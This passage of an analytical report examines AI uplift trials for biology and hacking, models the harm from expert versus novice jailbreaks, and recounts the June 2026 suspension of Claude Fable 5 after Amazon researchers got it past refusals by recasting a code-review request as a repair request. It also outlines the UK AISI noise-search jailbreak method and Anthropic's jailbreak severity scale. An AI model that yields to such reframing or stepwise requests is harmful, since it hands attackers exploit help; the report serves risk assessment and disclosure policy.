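The participants' difficulties suggest why accurate models did not help more. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and chemicals to choose, and novices lacked the knowledge to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it. Four in ten AI users never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to assess.

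One of the trial's co-authors, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), says the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters consulted, and several people lowered their estimates of current risk. The forecast completion rates had been 27% with AI and 12% without it. The co-author also warns that trials can understate what people will do with a model later, once they have had time to learn it and others have built tools around it. Four new leading models appeared during the trial.

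### Novices at a computer

AI has helped novices more with tasks that involve no physical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with several AI models and some with only the internet. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

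On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices using AI outscored experts who had only the internet and 15 to 30 minutes per question. But the models alone often outscored the novices using them. Overconfidence was common. When AI users said they were completely sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time.

The one benchmark that showed no improvement is relevant to the second baseline. All participants in that task received the scientific paper containing the key method, and those without AI scored 58%, against 53% for those with it. The models added nothing measurable once people had the right source. This is only one task, and the result is uncertain because the researchers left out part of the instructions by mistake and some models refused to help.

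The safeguards seem to have been a minor obstacle. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This doesn't show that 89.6% jailbroke a model. The figure comes from software that searched participants' writing for complaints, and many of the questions may not have triggered a refusal. UK AISI found that non-experts who used AI to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people using only the internet.

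Results for hacking have changed quickly. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the British institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had access to leading AI models. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

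In this trial, safeguards also slowed some beginners down. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those people needed three or more further messages. A jailbreak that removed the refusals might have saved them time. The trial did not include a group with unguarded models, so it can't show how many more attacks such a group would have completed.

Newer systems do more of the work themselves. In RAND's follow-up study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with human participants. They concluded that by April 2026 AI had made offensive hacking much more widely available than the 2025 models had, even to people without special expertise. The earlier trial's small effects are therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current agent.

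A beginner may not need a jailbreak either. *Script Kiddie Uplift* (2026), named after the slang for people who run attack tools they don't understand, tested ten models on eight simple hacking tasks. The models rarely refused requests made one step at a time, even when they recognised the danger in a separate test. In 101 attempts by 38 novices, those with AI-written code got nearly one step further on average.

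These trials compared people who had AI with people who did not, so they did not measure the effect of a jailbreak itself. An attacker without a jailbreak can still use an open model or ask a guarded one for the parts of the task it will help with. The uplift from a jailbreak is only what it adds to those options, which is probably less than the uplift from AI as a whole.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents let more people use specialised biological design tools, but can also "raise the ceiling" by letting experts test many more designs. A jailbreak of such a model could therefore give an expert something new by the second and third baselines, though not by the first.

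### A hundred experts or a hundred thousand novices

Even if a jailbreak only lowers the skill needed, the total harm depends on how many more people can then act:

expected cases of harm = users × share who get through × share of those who do harm

The following figures are invented. A jailbreak that requires expertise has 100 skilled users. Of these, 90% get through the safeguards, and 1 in 10 of those does harm, which gives 9 cases of harm. A jailbreak that anyone can copy has 100,000 novice users. Of these, 5% get through, and 1 in 1,000 of those does harm, which gives 5 cases.

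The experts cause more harm in this example, but not by much. The novices would cause as much harm if any one of their three figures were 1.8 times as high: 180,000 users, 9% getting through, or about 1 in 556 doing harm. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cases from experts | Cases from novices |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 9 | 5 |
| Weak safeguards let half of the novices through | 9 | 50 |
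| A better model doubles the share of novices who do harm | 9 | 10 |
| Practical obstacles cut that share to 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 0.5 |
| The company blocks the jailbreak after 20,000 novices have tried it | 9 | 1 |
| Each expert case does as much damage as ten novice cases | 90 | 5 |

Lower skill requirements are therefore the larger threat when many people want to do harm, safeguards are weak and the model can guide them through the remaining steps. They matter less when an attack also requires money, materials or hands-on skill. The laboratory trial suggests that these obstacles were still large for biology in mid-2025. These obstacles are smaller for hacking, since an agent can do much of the work on a computer.

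The calculation so far includes harm that users would have done without the jailbreak. Suppose that eight of the nine expert cases would have happened anyway, because experts can use public tools or edit an open model. If only one of the five novice cases would have happened anyway, the jailbreak adds one case among the experts and four among the novices. On this measure, the jailbreak makes the most difference to novices by lowering the skill they need, even though experts account for more of the total harm.

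The laboratory results leave a wide range for that difference. Suppose 5,000 novices get through and would have caused five cases with only the internet. If AI multiplied their chance of success by 1.42, it would add about two cases. At the top of the plausible range, 2.62, it would add about eight, and at the bottom it would prevent one. These multipliers come from separate laboratory tasks, not complete attacks, so they can't predict real harm.

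The formula applies to both readable and gibberish jailbreaks, but readability can change the numbers once the company blocks the original text. In the table, blocking that text after 20,000 attempts cuts the novice total to one case. If the other 80,000 people reworded a readable prompt and 1% of them still jailbroke the model, they would add 0.8 of a case.

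## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 a jailbreak made up of plain-language requests about computer code led the US government to restrict a commercial AI model for the first time. Anthropic and US officials disagreed about whether the model's answers were dangerous, and Anthropic responded by drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks.

### From launch to suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme.

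Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of testing before launch, in which testers found some weaknesses but no universal jailbreak. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. The two accounts are consistent only if this jailbreak worked on a limited range of requests.

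By 11 June researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it that day on a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did, and added that the hacking abilities of every leading company's models were a concern. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

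Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without explaining the threat. Anthropic received a directive at 5:21 p.m., and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg (2026) that it came from the Commerce Department. The directive used export controls, the laws that restrict sending sensitive technology abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Stan explains in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign.

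Talks had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### What the Amazon researchers asked for

The most detailed public account of the Amazon report comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review it. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to repair the code instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

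Fortune (2026) reports that the request that worked was three words long. It involved no role-play, false identity or cipher. Its wording would not have triggered a perplexity filter, although such filters sometimes flag code by mistake. A person reading it would have seen an ordinary programming request.

Most readable jailbreaks disguise a harmful request. This one used a harmless request that an honest programmer might send in exactly the same words. It worked because a model has to find a flaw before repairing it, and in doing the task it also reveals information that an attacker could use.

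Descriptions of the output also differ. On 12 June Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration that identified a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. By 30 June, after studying the evidence with Amazon and the government, it had added that in one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentions only scripts for testing patches. Both may be describing the same output, because one way to test a patch is to try the attack it should stop.

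The short request doesn't show that a novice could have used the technique. Amazon's researchers were specialists who knew where many of the flaws were and did part of the work by hand. No public account describes a test with novices.

CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that a second researcher's claim to have jailbroken the model also alarmed officials. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a claimed jailbreak by Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, that combined fictional stories with unusual characters, some of which resemble ordinary letters. Unlike Amazon's request, which was entirely plain, this attack mixed readable and odd-looking text.

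### Whether the jailbreak was narrow

Anthropic distinguishes universal jailbreaks from narrow ones, which unblock a specific harmful behaviour. It designed its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, a zone it calls the safety margin. A prompt that gets one of these requests past the classifiers is a "minor" jailbreak. On 12 June Anthropic called Amazon's finding a potential narrow jailbreak. By 30 June it had classed the finding as minor, because the technique gave access only to routine defensive work.

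Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued to officials that the bypass was narrow. That description fits its tasks better than its targets, because Amazon's request obtained help with one kind of task but could be attached to any piece of code. CNAS defines a universal jailbreak as added text that works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated subjects. Amazon's request was not universal by that definition, since it would not have helped with a phishing campaign or a biological weapon. It could still have been useful against many programs, though the public accounts don't give the number it worked on.

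Anthropic also argued that weaker models could find the same flaws, citing tests of models including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models that it asked to reproduce the exploit succeeded, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. It also said that other public models needed no bypass to find the flaws. The answers in Amazon's report therefore added nothing to what public tools could already provide.

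However, these tests cover only the flaws in the report, so they can't show whether the same request, applied to harder code, would have led Fable 5 to flaws that weaker models miss. Officials feared something like this. Axios' sources said Amazon had gained access to "portions" of Mythos, and an official said other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that foreign adversaries could do whatever US researchers had done. Because Fable 5 and Mythos share the same weights, a gap in Fable 5's safeguards could in principle expose Mythos-level abilities, but there is no public evidence that this one did.

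Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. No company can promise that, and Resilient Cyber points to a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the standards agency within the US Commerce Department, which had issued the directive, published the proof the same month.

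Many outside security experts sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls. The letter described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, SC Media reports. The signatories also argued that other commercial and open models could reproduce the findings. But Moussouris, who signed the letter, said her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of what defenders need from AI than of what this jailbreak could do. Moussouris had read the report, but at Anthropic's request, and she had previously spent years negotiating exemptions from export controls for defensive security work.

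The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason for acting. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it gave access to Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, questioned whether the decision rested on objective security concerns. The suspension is therefore weak evidence that the jailbreak was dangerous.

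While Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS considered the severity unresolved and blamed the lack of an established process. It proposed that two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and match the response to the risk. Options would include cutting off public access and milder measures such as a patch or identity checks.

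### The new classifier

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that the rest may yield information too vague to help an attacker. It also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. Amazon, whose testers helped improve the protections, was also satisfied. Amy Herzog, security chief of its cloud division, AWS, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Fable 5 would not give adversaries significant new capabilities.

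A 99% block rate offers less protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and 100 of them might attract attention. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

When the classifier blocks a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. For those vulnerabilities, the fix therefore mainly changes which model answers, rather than what the user can learn. The fix would matter more if someone used the technique to look for flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

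The classifier blocks more of ordinary programmers' harmless coding requests, but Anthropic has not said how many more. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defence, and argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that it did. When Resilient Cyber's writer asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks, the service switched to Opus 4.8.

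A readable jailbreak that resembles legitimate work can be harder to block without affecting honest users than an optimised string. Blocking a known gibberish suffix inconveniences almost nobody, because no honest user would type it, but blocking requests to repair code affects everyone who needs code repaired. Many readable jailbreaks don't resemble legitimate work. Long role-play templates, for example, rarely have an innocent use.

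### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The parties to the dispute had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic outlined one on 30 June and published a fuller draft within days, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four axes.

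| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker public models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
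| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret that a trusted tester keeps | Already public |

Adding the four scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers cannot lower it, but they might raise it if the model revealed an especially dangerous flaw, if no fix was likely soon, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with others. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring.

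The scale covers expertise in hacking under capability gain and expertise in using language models under ease of weaponisation. A jailbreak that needs no clever prompting can therefore score highly for ease even if only a trained hacker could use the answers.

It is less clear how the scale treats a jailbreak that helps only beginners. In its draft, Anthropic asks whether the capabilities are useful to experts "and not only novices", which suggests a low score. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes a broader test, under which a jailbreak can also be severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources needed for a harmful task. The difference matters because the sceptics' main argument is that readable jailbreaks only lower the skill needed.

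In late November 2026 Anthropic's page still called the scale an early draft, and the company does not appear to have published a revision.

### Scoring a readable prompt and an optimised string

The scores below are illustrative and don't come from Anthropic, although the last row follows from its account of the Amazon report. The first three rows assume that both texts unlock the same wide range of attacks on a model more capable than any public alternative.

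| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponisation | Discoverability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompt on a public forum | High | High | High | Full score |
| Optimised string that a tester reports in confidence | High | High | High | Zero |
| The same string after someone posts it online | High | High | High | Full score |
| Amazon's request to repair code | Zero | Scoring stops | Scoring stops | Scoring stops |

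Once both texts are public, they get the same scores. Both would probably be rated critical, because Mitchell reports that Anthropic's example of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

Readability can affect two of the axes, though it is not an axis itself. For discoverability, the draft gives an intermediate score to techniques that testers could find with standard effort. Someone might find a plain request by trying different wordings, but nobody would guess a 20-token string of gibberish. Readability can also make a jailbreak easier to weaponise if the attacker has to adapt it to each new task, since anyone can reword a prompt they understand.

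The score for ease also depends on what Anthropic means by the "recipe", which it assumes the attacker already has. If the recipe is a finished string, the attacker only has to paste it, so it scores as highly as a readable prompt. If it is the search method, the attacker still has to run the search.

Boundary point jailbreaking, the UK AI Security Institute's black-box search, takes specialist skill to run, but reusing the attack text it produces may take none. As CNAS describes it, the search adds random noise to harmful requests so that some get past the safeguards, then uses the share that succeed as a score to improve an attack text. It gradually removes the noise until the attack text works on the requests in their normal wording.

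Amazon's request shows how quickly discoverability can change. On 11 June the technique was in a private report. Within four days newspapers were printing the three words, which would give the technique a full score for discoverability. The model was already offline, so readers could not try the words on it.

By Anthropic's account, none of this affects the level, because the capability gain is zero. If officials were right that the request gave access to some of Mythos's abilities, the capability score would be above zero and the other three scores would count. The scale therefore reduces the dispute to the capability score but does not resolve it. Moussouris's view that nobody could fix the behaviour without harming defence would also be a reason to raise the level, but the draft does not make clear whether reviewers can do so after a zero has stopped the scoring.

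### Criticism of the scale

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber calls the four axes a solid foundation but warns that CVSS has worked poorly as a guide to which flaws to fix first. CVSS measures how severe a flaw could be but does not account for whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected system is exposed. Security teams now combine it with other measures, such as the estimated probability that a flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days.

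The jailbreak scale has a similar gap, because none of its axes covers what the model can reach. The same prompt is far more dangerous against an agent that can change a company's live systems than against a customer-service chatbot. CNAS proposes four axes of its own, and one of them, "depth", partly addresses this by distinguishing jailbreaks that work for a single reply from those that last through a conversation or an agent's long task. The other three (universality, unlocks and diffusion) roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability.

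Adding the scores can also rank a less dangerous jailbreak above a more dangerous one. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4. A public prompt that scores 1 for capability gain and 4 on each of the other axes would total 13. A secret jailbreak that scores 4 each for capability gain and breadth, 3 for ease and 0 for discoverability would total only 11, although the few people who had it could do much more damage with it. Reviewers could raise the second score, but the formula alone would tend to give higher scores to widely known jailbreaks, many of which are readable.

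Critics also question who should do the scoring. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility. It suggests that an independent body host the scale, such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. Resilient Cyber's writer is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale and want other developers to join, but they point out that companies have a reason to understate severity, because admitting to a universal jailbreak damages their reputation.

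### Reporting a jailbreak

A researcher who finds a software flaw traditionally tells the company privately, waits a few months for a fix and then publishes. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak first, but the government learned of it within days, before the two companies had agreed on its severity or a deadline for fixing it.

Independent researchers often have nowhere suitable to report jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report them as of August 2026. The two companies' programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks required researchers to sign confidentiality agreements, which could prevent them from warning other companies about a jailbreak that worked on several models. Google, Meta and xAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a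 universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Anthropic opened a separate programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the suspension. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish at a time agreed with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave credit outside pressure for these terms and want the same terms for biological and chemical risks. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected company and government body at once, and set a limited period of secrecy.

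Readability affects how much a researcher can safely publish. A researcher can describe an optimised suffix and report its success rate without printing the string, and readers would still have to run an optimisation search to get one. A one-sentence description of a readable jailbreak may let someone recreate it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a waiting period, while keeping full prompts confidential. For a technique as simple as Amazon's, even a general description reveals most of the prompt, so the fix has to come before any description is published.
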